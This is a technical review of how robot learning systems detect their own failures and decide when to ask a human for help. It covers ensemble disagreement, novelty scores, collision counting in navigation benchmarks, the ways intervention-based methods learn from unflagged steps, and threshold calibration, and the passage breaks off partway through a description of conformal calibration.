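LIBERO-Plus is a set of simulated household tasks with altered conditions, such as a moved camera, different lighting or noisy images. These changes cause many of the failures. The policy succeeded in 79% of attempts on the unaltered tasks but only 34% when the camera had moved. The two novelty scores flagged 99% of the failures, but also nearly two thirds of the successes, because an odd camera angle is novel even when the policy succeeds. Disagreement missed a few more failures but raised about half as many false alarms.

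On the real arm, Römer and colleagues put unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan in the background. The arm failed in 67 of 152 attempts, and disagreement missed 40% of the failures on average. The share varied a lot by task:

- 14% when the arm had to put a bowl on a plate
- 36% when it had to stack bowls
- 70% when it had to put a Lego brick into a drawer and close it

On the drawer task, logpZO was the better detector. It flagged 72% of the failures and raised false alarms in 31% of the successes. Römer and colleagues don't explain why disagreement did so badly there. The arm first has to pull the brick off a Lego plate, and perhaps both policies responded to a slightly wrong grip as if it were normal.

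Enlarging the ensemble from two policies to four raised balanced accuracy on the real arm from 73% to 78%, but computing each series of movements then took about two and a half times as long as with the policy alone. The second policy does not have to be trained separately. When it was a copy of the first with random noise added to its weights, balanced accuracy was still 68%, after a search over many noise levels.

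Whether disagreement is the best score depends on how harmful a missed failure is. RND-OE missed only 2% of the failures on the real arm, but it also interrupted 60% of the successful attempts. A supervisor might accept that many interruptions from one robot working near people, but could hardly keep up with them from ten robots.

These are all task failures. Leaving a T-shaped block in the wrong place harms nobody, and Römer and colleagues do not record whether the arm hit anything.

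### Contact in successful attempts

Navigation data show how much a success rate can leave out. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested six published agents that follow written instructions through simulated homes. An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal. Their benchmark, VLN-SAFE, also records contact with walls and furniture.

Depending on the agent, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful attempts included contact. OmniNav had both the highest success rate and the highest share of successes with contact. On a second set of instructions with longer routes, the shares were 78% and 79% for the two agents tested. The first contact typically came well before the goal, between a third and a half of the way through the attempt.

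The simulator has a map of the floor where the agent can stand, and it flags "contact" whenever it has to shorten a forward movement to keep the agent on that floor. The flag doesn't record force or damage, and the simulation has no moving people to run into. A real robot would probably have touched something wherever contact is flagged, but some of those touches would be harmless.

Contact is also easy to overlook because simulators normally let an agent slide along an obstacle. Pham and colleagues repeated the test with sliding turned off, so an agent stayed where it was after driving into a wall. Success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, with the largest drop in OmniNav, from 67.5% to 31.4%. Depending on the agent, 44% to 91% of the attempts that had succeeded with contact now failed, compared with 11% to 42% of those that had succeeded without it.

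Tests such as those of Römer and colleagues use task outcomes as labels, so an alarm in a successful attempt counts as a false alarm even if the attempt included contact. The navigation agent ETP-R1 reached the goal in 64.6% of its attempts, and 41.7% of those successes included contact, so about 27% of all attempts were successes with contact. A score that raised an alarm in all of these would lose accuracy in such a test. A score can therefore have a low false-alarm rate for task failure because it ignores collisions.

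Task failure is still related to contact. For every agent, at least 58% of the blocked or shortened movements happened in failed attempts. An alarm that caught all failures would also catch a large part of the collisions, but it would come too late if it went off after the first collision.

Researchers who record contact can still undercount it. Some infer contact when the agent fails to move, which works badly if the agent can slide. Pham and colleagues found that this method missed contact in 78% to 88% of the attempts where it occurred. For ETP-R1, it would have put the share of successful attempts with contact at 6.4% instead of 41.7%.

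### Policy scores just before a collision

Pham and colleagues also asked whether an agent's own scores give any warning of a collision within the next three steps. They took three numbers from each agent's ranking of its options, where available:

- the entropy, which is high when the agent rates many options about equally
- the margin between the two best options
- the probability it assigns to stopping

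They compared these numbers with the clearance in depth images, the distance from the agent's body to the nearest visible surface after the next step. They turned sliding off for this test.

The tests measure how well a score catches failures by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the score is higher for a randomly chosen decision that led to a collision within three steps than for a randomly chosen one that did not. A score that is no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

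On the main set of instructions, the policy scores ranged from 0.301 to 0.673, and the depth clearance from 0.759 to 0.832. A value well below 0.5 is still informative, because an engineer could reverse the score. But the scores that needed reversing varied from agent to agent, so the engineer would have to identify them separately for each policy.

Many of these decisions came from agents that were already stuck and kept pushing against the same wall. Their next collision is easy to predict because an agent that has failed to move forward from a position will almost certainly fail again. For ETP-R1, all 28,428 forward steps that repeated an earlier blocked step ended in a collision. The first contact matters more for safety. At positions where the agent had not been stuck before, the policy scores reached only 0.478 to 0.645, while depth clearance still reached 0.714 to 0.851.

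The agents were often confident in the dangerous option. At most 4% of the decisions that led to a collision had a safe alternative scored within 10 points of the chosen option. Agents that choose between moving forward, turning and stopping always have a safe option, since turning or stopping cannot cause contact in this simulator, but they usually scored it much lower than the option they chose.

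Depth clearance has an advantage in this comparison because it measures the distance to the obstacle directly, whereas the policy scores only reflect which option the agent prefers. This difference also makes the comparison useful for robot-gated learning, because a signal that includes the wall's position can warn of a collision even if the policy has learned nothing about walls. Pham and colleagues use depth clearance in a guard that blocks risky steps.

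Each policy score comes from one copy of a policy, so none of them is ensemble variance. An agent can be confident in a choice that another copy would not make. In these six agents, a policy's confidence was a poor warning of collisions, but the results don't show whether several copies would have disagreed.

### How accurate the policy has to be

*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) compares uncertainty scores from one network with scores from several. The networks classified recordings of human activities, so there was no robot and no series of actions in which errors could build up. The paper measures how reliably each score is higher for wrong classifications than for right ones.

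Uncertainty ranked the errors reliably only when the network was accurate enough. Gaus and colleagues trained the same type of network on between 5% and 70% of the training data, three times for each amount. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was clearly positive in all three runs, and varied little between them, only once accuracy reached about 33% on one dataset, 58% on another and 70% on the third, so no single threshold applies to all three datasets.

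This is a problem for a robot that learns from intervention, since its policy is least accurate at the start, when it most needs help. Römer and colleagues' Push-T policy, which failed four times in five, may have been similarly inaccurate. The comparison is loose, though, because a policy can choose well at most steps and still fail the task.

Once the networks were accurate enough, the choice of score made little difference. Gaus and colleagues tested seven scores: four based on a single network's probabilities, two based on running one network 30 times with random parts switched off, and the entropy of an ensemble of three networks. On EGO4D, a first-person video dataset on which the network was right 63.5% of the time, the scores' AUROCs for detecting errors ranged from 0.647 to 0.673, and the ensemble did slightly better than the rest. When the thresholds were set to let the same number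 of cases through for every score, the other six led to the same decision as the simplest score in at least 97.8% of cases.

The manipulation tests suggest that this does not hold for robots in general, so the VLN-SAFE results may not apply to ensembles. ACE also measures the spread of a single policy's proposals, and Römer and colleagues found that it flagged 22% of the failures on the real arm, while disagreement between two policies flagged 60%. One possible reason is that a robot often has several good ways to reach for a bowl, whereas a video has one correct label, so a spread of answers suggests an error. An ensemble might therefore have done better than entropy in VLN-SAFE, but nobody has tested this.

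Gaus and colleagues also left some activities out of training and then tested the network on recordings of them. The entropy of the network's answers detected these new activities with an AUROC of only 0.35 on EGO4D. The network's top answer had an average probability of 74% for activities it had never seen, compared with 66% for those it had. The researchers suggest that the new activities shared movements and visual features with known ones, so the network assigned them to the nearest known type with high confidence. When they left out the rarest activities instead, the AUROC rose to 0.67. Unfamiliar situations are thus harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones.

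### Where disagreement works

The strongest evidence for trained ensembles comes from *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to estimate uncertainty from a single policy instead of an ensemble and includes ensembles of two policies as a reference. The researchers used three simulated tasks from robomimic, a standard set of manipulation problems, in which an arm lifts an object, moves a can or fits a square nut. They moved the gripper away from its usual starting position, by up to 20 centimetres in one task, and also moved the object in two of the tasks. Each task had 350 attempts.

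The trained ensembles detected failures better than every single-policy method, including the one that Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues propose. Several conditions favoured them:

- The displaced starts put the arm in positions outside its demonstrations, which is where copies of a policy are most likely to diverge.
- Each member went through its own full training run, and neither was a fine-tuned copy of a shared large model.
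- Each policy had 200 demonstrations by skilled operators for a single task.

In the Push-T experiment, by contrast, the test conditions had not shifted, and the policy was trained on only 50 demonstrations. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most, but both fit the idea that disagreement detects departures from the demonstrations better than it detects errors in familiar situations.

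The robomimic test may somewhat overstate how well disagreement catches failures. The thresholds came from successful attempts with normal starts, and displaced starts presumably cause more failures, so a score that only measured the displacement might also have done well. The comparison included no novelty score, such as RND-OE, to check this. The test again measured task failures and did not count collisions.

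For very large policies, training a second copy may take too much computation, so researchers approximate the copies. One approach keeps the trained policy and treats the weights of its last layer as uncertain, with a spread that reflects how closely the training data determine them. Each random draw of these weights gives a slightly different policy. A method called BayesDiff estimates how much the draws would differ without running them all, but it doesn't account for each policy keeping the same weights through all the steps that generate its movements.

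Treating the shifts at different steps as independent makes the variance too small. Suppose there are T steps, each 1/T long, and a draw of the weights shifts the velocity by 1 unit. The same shift at every step adds up to T · (1/T) = 1, which contributes 1² = 1 to the variance. If the shifts were independent, their variances would add up to only T · (1/T²) = 1/T. With 100 steps, the reported variance would be a hundredth of the true one, and finer steps would make the same policy seem more certain. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that BayesDiff's variance shrinks at this rate. In their robomimic test, it recovered only 6% to 23% of the correct variance. Their method, Coherent Moment Propagation, tracks how the weights and the movements depend on each other, and came within 0.2% of the correct variance.

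A faulty calculation can therefore give a low variance even when the copies would disagree if run. The correction also helped detect failures. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues chose nine more simulated tasks on which the policy succeeded in 30% to 70% of attempts. On these tasks, the better of their two variants reached a balanced accuracy of 79%, the highest of all the single-policy methods. They did not train an ensemble for these tasks, so it is unclear whether the lead of ensembles on robomimic extends to larger policies.

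Even a correct variance barely reflected the added difficulty of a vague instruction. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues gave a policy the same scene with instructions ranging from a full description of a yellow banana and a red bowl to "Put the fruit in the bowl", and the uncertainty hardly changed under any of the methods. They then fed the network's internal summaries of the images and the instruction directly into the last layer, with weights of zero so that the policy's actions stayed the same. With this change, the uncertainty rose under every method but one as the instructions became vaguer. The original last layer had apparently received too little information about the instruction for a change in its weights to matter. Kobayashi's ten policies, which share every layer except the last, could have the same weakness.

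## What does a missed violation cost the learning?

When a robot asks for help in time, the human can prevent the harm, and the recorded correction becomes training data. A missed violation produces no correction, so the robot may repeat the mistake in similar situations. Some learning methods could make this worse, because they treat a step without an intervention as evidence that the robot acted well.

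### A loss with no term for the missed state

Cai and colleagues train the novice by minimising the supervised loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl\|\pi(s_i)-a_i\bigr\|^2 ,$$

where the sum runs over the N pairs of states $s_i$ and expert actions $a_i$ in the human buffer, and $\pi(s_i)$ is the novice's action in the same state. They train the novice this way for every interactive method in their comparison, so that they can compare the rules for calling the expert fairly. The scheme comes from Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger. The robot's own steps go into a separate novice buffer, which plays no part in this loss.

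A state in which the robot did not ask for help adds no term to the sum. Suppose the buffer holds 100 states and the squared error is 0.01 in each, so the loss is 0.01. In another state, the car is heading for a stopped lorry, and the novice drives on (0) where the expert would brake fully (−1). If that state were added to the buffer, its squared error of 1 would nearly double the loss, to about 0.02, and training would mostly correct the novice's action there. If the robot never asked for help in that state, the loss stays at 0.01, and an engineer monitoring it has no reason to suspect a problem.

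The novice's action in the missed state can still change, because the network uses the same weights for all states. If the human has braked for a similar lorry elsewhere, that label may also correct this error. If the labels for nearby states all come from clear roads, they train the network to keep driving.

The EnsembleDAgger experiments avoided this problem because their expert labelled every step. A missed violation could ruin a run, but the next round of training still included the right action. Robot-gated learning leaves many steps unlabelled. In Cai and colleagues' MetaDrive comparison, EnsembleDAgger took about 3,600 steps to collect 2,000 expert actions, leaving about 1,600 steps unlabelled. ThriftyDAgger took about 9,500 steps to collect the same number, leaving about 7,500 unlabelled. Most of the unlabelled steps may have been harmless, but if any were violations, the learner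 had no expert action to learn from at those steps.

### How the error can persist

One missed violation can lead to more. When the robot's networks agree on the wrong action, the robot makes no request, so the human buffer gains no expert action for that state and the next round of training may leave the error in place. Labels from similar states also accumulate and can bring the networks into closer agreement, which makes a request even less likely.

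The loss and the contents of the buffer directly imply that the label is missing. The MetaDrive trace also shows one case where the variance was low when the expert took over. The claims that the error then survives retraining and that the variance falls further are both inferences.

Kelly and colleagues' reasoning gives some support for the falling variance. They expect high variance where data are sparse because they assume that an ensemble behaves roughly like a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unknown values from labelled points and is more certain close to those points. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, the variance at a point depends on where the labelled points are but not on the labels' values, and an extra label can never increase it.

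For example, suppose the model starts with a predicted steering value of 0 and a variance of 1 everywhere. It then receives one exact label from a state that it treats as 90% correlated with the missed state, which lowers the variance at the missed state to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If the label was 0 ("straight ahead"), the prediction for the missed state is still 0. If the expert would swerve at −0.6 there, the model's error is still 0.6, even though its variance has fallen by 81%.

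Real ensembles only approximate this, and retraining might by chance make the networks disagree about the missed state after all.

Repeatedly driving through a state does not by itself lower the variance there, because under Cai and colleagues' loss a visit without a request adds no training data. A robot could pass the same junction 500 times without asking for help, and none of those passes would enter the human buffer. The variance there would fall only because of labels from the early demonstrations or from requests in similar places. The loop is therefore most likely where a dangerous state looks much like well-labelled safe ones, as when a road with a lorry in the distance looks much like the same road when it is clear.

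To find out how often the loop occurs, researchers would have to follow individual missed states through later rounds of training. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Kelly and colleagues do this.

### An invented count

In a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps, the novice's action would be a violation at 20 steps. The switch-to-human rule flags 12 of the 20 and raises 48 false alarms. If each request yields one expert action, the human buffer gains 60 labels, of which 12, or 20%, concern violations. If the rule had flagged all 20 with the same number of false alarms, the share would have been 20 out of 68, or 29%.

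The other 8 violations add no data to the human buffer. They are among the 940 steps in the novice buffer, where they make up less than 1% and are not marked differently from the rest.

The harm to learning depends on whether the 8 missed violations resemble the 12 flagged ones. If all 20 involve a car cutting in, 12 examples of braking may be enough to teach the novice to brake every time. But the rule flagged the 12 for their high variance, so the two groups probably differ. Perhaps the 12 are cases where the robot drifts towards the verge, and the 8 are cases where a car cuts in.

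Suppose training then eliminates the drifting. In the next 1,000 steps, with the same traffic, the robot commits 8 violations and flags none of them. Violations have fallen from 20 to 8, but the share that the rule misses has risen from 40% to 100%.

The number of requests would also fall, which is hard to interpret. In the last round of Kelly and colleagues' driving experiment, the human-gated method collected fewer labels than planned because the novice had learned to avoid unsafe areas. The human was watching, so the drop was a sign of improvement. In robot-gated learning, requests can also drop because the networks' outputs now agree even where they are still wrong.

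### Labels that arrive after the mistake

A missed violation sometimes leads to a request for help a little later. The car leaves the road, the view becomes unfamiliar, the variance rises, and the human steers the car back. The buffer then contains the recovery but not the action that would have kept the car on the road.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, although it would be better to avoid the situation.

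In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) also show mathematically that a policy trained only on interventions can imitate the expert's recoveries almost as well as possible and still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the need for them. In their experiment, a one-tenth-scale car learned to take a sharp right turn under human supervision. With HG-DAgger, the car needed 223 expert steps before it consistently avoided collisions, compared with 311 for their own method. But its final policy weaved from side to side, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for their method and 0.0114 for a human driver. They attribute the weaving to the training data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries.

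That human was watching throughout. If a robot waits for its variance to rise, and that happens only once the car is off course, it may collect recoveries that start even later.

### Silence as approval

Spencer and colleagues' method did better because it also used the steps where the human let the car drive. If a person is watching and doesn't take over, the robot is probably doing well enough. This idea first appeared in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), an earlier paper by the same group, and several other methods now use it.

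Expert Intervention Learning trains a network to give each state and action a cost Q, and the robot takes the action with the lowest cost. When the human takes over, the algorithm labels the last 15 steps before the takeover as bad and everything earlier as good enough. The penalty is Q − B for a good-enough step with a cost above a threshold B, and B − Q for a bad step with a cost below B. If B is 0 and the network has correctly given a dangerous action a cost of 0.4, labeling that action good enough produces a penalty of 0.4, and training pushes the cost down. A wrong good-enough label can therefore erase something the robot had already learned, which a missing label cannot do directly.

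RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns to maximise a sum of rewards. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. A missed violation therefore gets 0, like any safe step. Because the algorithm estimates long-run consequences, it can still trace part of the penalty from a later intervention back to the violation, but if no intervention follows, there is no penalty to trace.

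Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, go furthest, because their system, Sirius, trains the policy to copy the robot's own actions. It sorts the data into four classes and gives each a weight:

- Human interventions make up half of the weighted data, however rare they are.
- Demonstrations keep their original share.
- The 15 robot steps before each intervention get a weight of zero. This corresponds to the operator's reaction time of about two seconds.
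- All other robot steps fill the remaining share.

Suppose the data are 15% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 5% steps just before an intervention and 70% other robot steps. The share of other robot steps has to fall from 70% to 35%, so each gets a weight of 0.5, while each intervention step gets a weight of 5. If a missed violation is among the other robot steps, the policy learns to repeat it.

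To see how much the weights help, suppose all 20 violations in the invented count involve the same situation, in which the expert brakes (−1) and the novice drives on (0). Training on the 12 corrections alone would give the right answer, −1. Adding the 8 missed steps with equal weight changes the action with the smallest squared error to −0.6, which is too little braking. With a weight of 5 for the corrections and 0.5 for the missed steps, it is −0.94. Sirius predicts a distribution over actions instead of a single value, so it might give driving on a probability of about 6%.

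Liu and colleagues also provide evidence that copying bad robot steps does harm. In two simulated assembly tasks, the policy's success rate fell when they stopped excluding the 15 steps before each human intervention and treated them as ordinary robot data. The human had effectively rejected those steps, so the test resembles storing missed violations as normal behaviour.

Silent attempts may add little to the learning anyway. When Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 attempts, only discarding those with the fewest interventions first matched or beat keeping everything. They suggest that this works because it keeps the most human corrections and a wider range of events.

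### How much can silence reveal?

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, turn the reasoning about silence into a formula. They model the probability that a human intervenes as

$$P(\text{intervene})=\Phi(g-c),$$

where g is how much better the human's own action would be than what they expect the robot to do, c reflects the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Let c be 1. If the robot is doing as well as the human would (g = 0), the human intervenes with a probability of 16%. If it is doing much worse (g = 2), the probability is 84%. Silence is then about five times as likely when the robot is doing well, so it is decent evidence of good behaviour.

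However, if the human is in another room, the probability that they intervene is zero whatever the robot does, so their silence is not evidence of what they think of the robot.

In robot-gated learning, the robot's silence means that its networks agreed. In the invented count, the robot made no request at 932 of the 980 safe steps (95%) and at 8 of the 20 violations (40%), so silence was 2.4 times as likely at a safe step as at a violation. For Römer and colleagues' disagreement score on Push-T, silence was only 1.4 times as likely in a successful attempt as in a failed one. Approval based on silence is therefore only as reliable as the detector, and training on it teaches the robot that the mistakes the detector misses are acceptable.

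Combining RLIF with a variance test would also teach the policy to avoid unfamiliar places, because the penalty would fall on steps that lead to disagreement among the networks. The policy could receive a reward of −1 for entering an empty but unfamiliar side street, yet it would receive 0 for a collision that all the networks steered towards.

These predictions concern combinations that the papers do not test. Spencer, Luo, Liu, Korkmaz and their colleagues all assume a supervisor who can take over at any time. Liu and colleagues chose human gating so that every task would succeed, but they also name constant monitoring as a limitation and suggest adding automatic error detection to relieve the operator. If the operator then stopped watching, the old rule for interpreting a lack of intervention would no longer be valid.

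Luo and colleagues tested how much the timing of interventions matters. Their simulated expert either intervened at random or usually intervened when the robot's action was clearly worse than its own. Random timing lowered the average score from 78 to 35 for a robot hand rotating a pen, from 104 to 67 for a two-legged walker and from 109 to 91 for a hopping robot, on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert. The drop was largest with poor experts. With the best expert, the walker's score fell only from 109 to 107. Random timing penalises good actions as well as letting bad ones pass, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missed violations.

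The passive expert in Spencer and colleagues' driving simulation is a closer match. They varied how badly the car had to drive before a simulated expert took over. When the expert almost never intervened, the car received neither corrections nor demonstrations and failed to learn. In another experiment, a simulated expert scored similar-looking states inconsistently, so the algorithm labeled some bad states as good and some good ones as bad. Performance stopped improving, but false approval cannot fully explain this because the same thing happened with HG-DAgger, which does not learn from the expert's silence.

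Even when a human is watching, a period without intervention might mean approval, patience or a failure to notice the problem. In interviews for *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), inexperienced operators reported that they relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping or making no progress. An experienced operator had deliberately given the robot time to explore by itself. Discarding 15 steps before each takeover deals with slow reactions, but it does nothing about a problem that never leads to a takeover.

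### A different way to store silent steps

A system can also learn from unflagged steps without treating them as expert actions. In *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) train the policy on expert actions and store the robot's own steps as non-expert data, except that the last step of a successful attempt always counts as expert data. A second network learns to tell the two kinds of data apart, and the robot stops and asks for help when its recent steps look unlike an expert's.

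With this arrangement, a missed violation makes similar steps slightly more likely to trigger a request later. But good robot steps also count as non-expert data, which can cause false alarms. The missed violation still has no corrective label unless a human happens to be watching and stops the robot.

The table compares how the methods treat a robot step when no intervention soon follows. The last column assumes a robot-gated system used the same rule with nobody watching.

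| Method | Treatment of the step | What a missed violation would become |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (Kelly and colleagues) | Leaves it out of training | A missing label |
| Expert Intervention Learning (Spencer and colleagues) | Labels it good enough | An action with an acceptable cost |
| RLIF (Luo and colleagues) | Gives it a reward of 0 | A step with the same reward as a safe one |
| Sirius (Liu and colleagues) | Copies it | An action to imitate |
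| MILE (Korkmaz and Bıyık) | Counts it as a human decision not to intervene | Evidence that the action was good enough |
| FIRE (Ablett and colleagues) | Stores it as non-expert data | An example of how an expert does not act |

A robot-gated system could avoid false approval by recording whether anyone was watching and leaving unobserved steps out of the approved data, but it would still lack a label for the missed violation.

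### Errors that remain in MetaDrive

Cai and colleagues come closest to measuring the cost for learning. They can look up their network expert's action at every step, even when the novice has control. They call a state safety-critical if the expert's action, made up of a steering value and an acceleration value between −1 and 1, has a length above 0.5:

$$\sqrt{a_{\text{steer}}^2+a_{\text{accel}}^2}>0.5 .$$

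The deviation ratio is the share of these states in which the novice's action is a deviation. It stayed markedly lower with AIM, Cai and colleagues' learned signal for requesting help, than with EnsembleDAgger or ThriftyDAgger. After 5,000 steps, AIM's ratio was nearly the same as that of PVP, a human-gated method. Cai and colleagues plot these results without giving values in the text, so the size of the gap is hard to state.

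They conclude that variance rules with fixed thresholds make the robot ask for help too rarely when safety is at risk, so errors persist. But during the first 4,000 steps, the robot requested more help under the two variance-based methods than under AIM, so too few requests overall cannot explain their higher deviation ratio. More likely, many of the requests came in the wrong states. The deviation ratio cannot confirm this, because it does not record whether the robot asked for help in a given state. The higher ratio shows that more errors remained, which is consistent with the loop, but poor use of the available labels could have the same result. ThriftyDAgger also uses a risk estimate, so its result does not reflect variance alone.

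The definition of a safety-critical state is also a poor proxy for a violation. Cai and colleagues intend it to capture sudden braking and sharp turns, but the formula doesn't distinguish braking from accelerating. An expert who accelerates at 0.6 on an empty straight road is in a "safety-critical" state. If the novice accelerates at only 0.1, it may count as deviating, although nothing is at risk. Conversely, an expert might avoid a traffic cone by steering at −0.3 and braking at −0.3. That action has a length of 0.42, so the state doesn't count as safety-critical, even if the novice drives into the cone.

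The threshold is also so low that about 80% of states would qualify if the expert's actions were spread evenly over the whole range. The real share depends on how the expert drives, but in fast traffic ordinary acceleration could account for much of it. The ratio is best understood as how often the novice disagrees with the expert when the expert acts forcefully.

A second experiment tests the quality of the collected labels, separately from their number and from everything else that happened while the robot was learning. Cai and colleagues took each method's human buffer, removed the warm-up demonstrations and trained a new policy from scratch on the first T labels, with T up to 2,000. The new policy had no contact with the simulator during training.

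Policies trained on AIM's buffer succeeded about as often as those trained on PVP's for nearly every value of T, so the labels a robot collected by choosing when to ask were about as useful as those from constant supervision. The paper again plots the results but does not quantify the difference from the variance-based buffers.

The retraining test supports the idea that the timing of requests affects what a robot can learn, but it does not show that a buffer is worse because it lacks the missed violations. A robot would also learn poorly from a buffer full of false alarms on straight roads, or from one with long interventions made up of nearly identical steps. To separate these causes, one could add the expert's actions for the missed violations to a variance-based buffer, remove the same number of other labels and train again. This would need no new human effort, since the MetaDrive expert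 can label any state.

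## Can a lower threshold catch the missed violations?

A robot with a lower threshold asks for help in more states, so it misses fewer violations or at worst the same number. It also raises more false alarms. The number of extra false alarms depends on how the variance at the missed violations compares with the variance at ordinary, safe steps.

### Putting a price on both errors

Gaus and colleagues give a formula for this trade-off. A system acts on its own if its uncertainty is at most a threshold τ, and otherwise defers to a fallback such as waiting or calling a human. The expected cost per decision is

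$$J(\tau)=C_{\text{err}}\cdot \text{Risk}(\tau)\cdot \text{Cov}(\tau)+C_{\text{def}}\cdot\bigl(1-\text{Cov}(\tau)\bigr),$$

where Cov(τ) is the share of decisions the system makes itself, Risk(τ) is the error rate among those decisions, and $C_{\text{err}}$ and $C_{\text{def}}$ are the costs of one error and one deferral. For a robot-gated system, the first term is the price of errors it didn't ask about, and the second is the price of its requests, necessary or not.

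On the video dataset EGO4D, the network was wrong 36.5% of the time overall and 19.9% of the time in the tenth of cases where it was most confident. Suppose the penalty for deferring instead of acting is 1. If the penalty for an error is 2, the average penalty per decision is 0.73 when the network always acts and 0.94 when it acts only on the most confident tenth, so it should always act. If the penalty for an error is 20, those averages rise to 7.3 and 1.30, both worse than the penalty of 1 for never acting. Acting is then better than deferring only when the chance of an error is below one in 20.

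Gaus and colleagues varied the ratio of the two costs from 0.5 to 20. The best threshold fell from 1.0, at which the system always acts, to 0.236, at which it defers often.

They also simulated a robot that had to get through a narrow passage by going left, right or straight ahead. As the robot acted on its own more often, its collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352 and its mean total cost from 1.52 to 3.73. When they held the share of autonomous decisions at about 40%, four uncertainty scores led to nearly the same collision rate, so the choice of threshold mattered much more than the choice of score.

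The stylised simulation arbitrarily maps the seven EGO4D activity labels to the three directions, so a "collision" mostly reflects a misclassified video. Deferring carried a fixed penalty and meant waiting safely. Penalties and collisions rose substantially when the fallback was to drive straight on instead. The formula also assumes that the fallback never fails, which is optimistic for a human who has to look up from other work.

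A more basic problem with the formula is that a robot-gated system lacks the data to calculate Risk(τ). This is the error rate at steps where the system acted alone, so calculating it requires the right answers for those steps. Gaus and colleagues had labels for every video, but a robot has no expert actions for the steps where it didn't ask for help.

### Violations that look like ordinary steps

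No threshold can separate a violation from safe steps that have the same variance. In the invented run of 1,000 steps, the rule flagged 12 of 20 violations and raised 48 false alarms at the 980 safe steps. Suppose the variance at each of the 8 missed violations equals the median of the safe steps. To flag them, an engineer has to lower the threshold to that median, which also triggers requests at about half of the safe steps, or 490. The robot then asks for help at 510 steps instead of 60, with about 55 more false alarms for each additional violation it flags.

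If the variance at the missed violations were higher than at 90% of safe steps, a threshold low enough to catch them would raise false alarms at only about 10% of safe steps. But if all the networks agree on driving towards the lorry, the variance could be lower than at 95% of safe steps, and a threshold low enough to catch that violation would put the human in control almost all the time.

In Pham and colleagues' navigation tests, violations ranked close to the median. At positions where the agent had not been stuck before, the agents' own scores ranked the average decision that led to a collision above only 48% to 65% of the harmless ones. Ensemble variance might rank collisions higher than these single-policy scores did.

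### What the extra requests cost

Hoque and colleagues' formula measures the burden on the human. Suppose requests come in blocks of 10 steps and each switch takes another 10 steps. The original 60 requests then form 6 blocks, for a burden of 120 steps. The 510 requests form 51 blocks, for a burden of 1,020 steps, which is more than if the human had driven the whole run.

Frequent switching can also make the human's labels worse, which is why Kelly and colleagues proposed human gating. They add that two controllers that are each stable alone can become unstable when control passes back and forth between them. Agia limits false alarms because a system that raises them often is impractical to use. These arguments come from experience and related fields, and neither Kelly and colleagues nor Kobayashi measured how an operator's accuracy changes with the number of requests.

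Kobayashi's simulations suggest that too much expert control harms the learning. The policies trained under the strict distance threshold, which left the expert mostly in control, handled random disturbances worse than those trained under the loose one. Kobayashi attributes this to a lack of exploration. A robot that rarely strays gives the expert few chances to demonstrate a recovery. He tightened only the distance test, but a very low variance threshold would also put the expert in control of most steps.

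### Thresholds learned from takeovers

Menda and colleagues offered no method for choosing the variance threshold, so Kelly and colleagues learned one from the human. In HG-DAgger, the computer logs the ensemble's variance each time the human takes control. After training, it sets the threshold to the mean of the last quarter of these values, because they come from the policies most like the final policy.

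To test the threshold, Kelly and colleagues started the simulated car in states with similar speeds, headings and distances to obstacles, but with variances above or below the threshold. The car had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when it started below the threshold, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 departures when it started above. They then used the variance to map safe and dangerous areas around the car in 40 random layouts. The learned threshold was close to the best possible by every measure they examined. With a slightly higher threshold, dangerous areas were marked as safe, and with a lower one, safe road was marked as dangerous.

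This is good evidence that variance carries information about risk on that road, but cars that started below the threshold still hit something about once every 1.6 kilometres. Some of those collisions may have happened after the variance had risen, in which case those were not missed violations.

The mean is also a lenient threshold for deciding when a robot should hand control to a human. If the variances at four takeovers were 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.14, the threshold would be 0.05, and a robot using it would have missed three of the four takeovers. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy and left automatic switching for future work.

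CubeDAgger works the other way round. Kobayashi fixes the threshold first and trains the ensemble to fit it. For each component of the action, an extra term in the loss pushes the networks towards

$$\epsilon\,\bar\sigma\;\le\;\max_k |a^*-a_k|\;\le\;\bar\sigma ,$$

where $a^*$ is the expert's recorded value, $a_k$ is network k's value, $\bar\sigma$ is the threshold for the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant. The upper limit keeps even the worst network within the threshold of the expert. The lower limit stops all the networks from matching the expert perfectly, which would make the ensemble useless.

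The variance can't exceed the networks' mean squared distance from the expert, so wherever the upper limit holds, the standard deviation also stays within the threshold. This should prevent false alarms in states the expert has labelled. In simulation, this change alone produced clearly more robust policies than the strict EnsembleDAgger rule, and scores during data collection were similar.

But the constraint applies only to states with a recorded expert action, so nothing in it raises the variance at an unlabelled state where the networks agree on a dangerous action. The full version of CubeDAgger also blends the expert's action with the robot's at every step, so a human must operate the controls throughout.

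### Conformal calibration

Many recent failure detectors set their threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical procedure that limits how often a score crosses the threshold on data similar to the data used to set it. The procedure works as follows when those data come from successful attempts.

1. Run the policy and collect n successful attempts that played no part in training the score, say 19.
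2. Record the highest score in each attempt.
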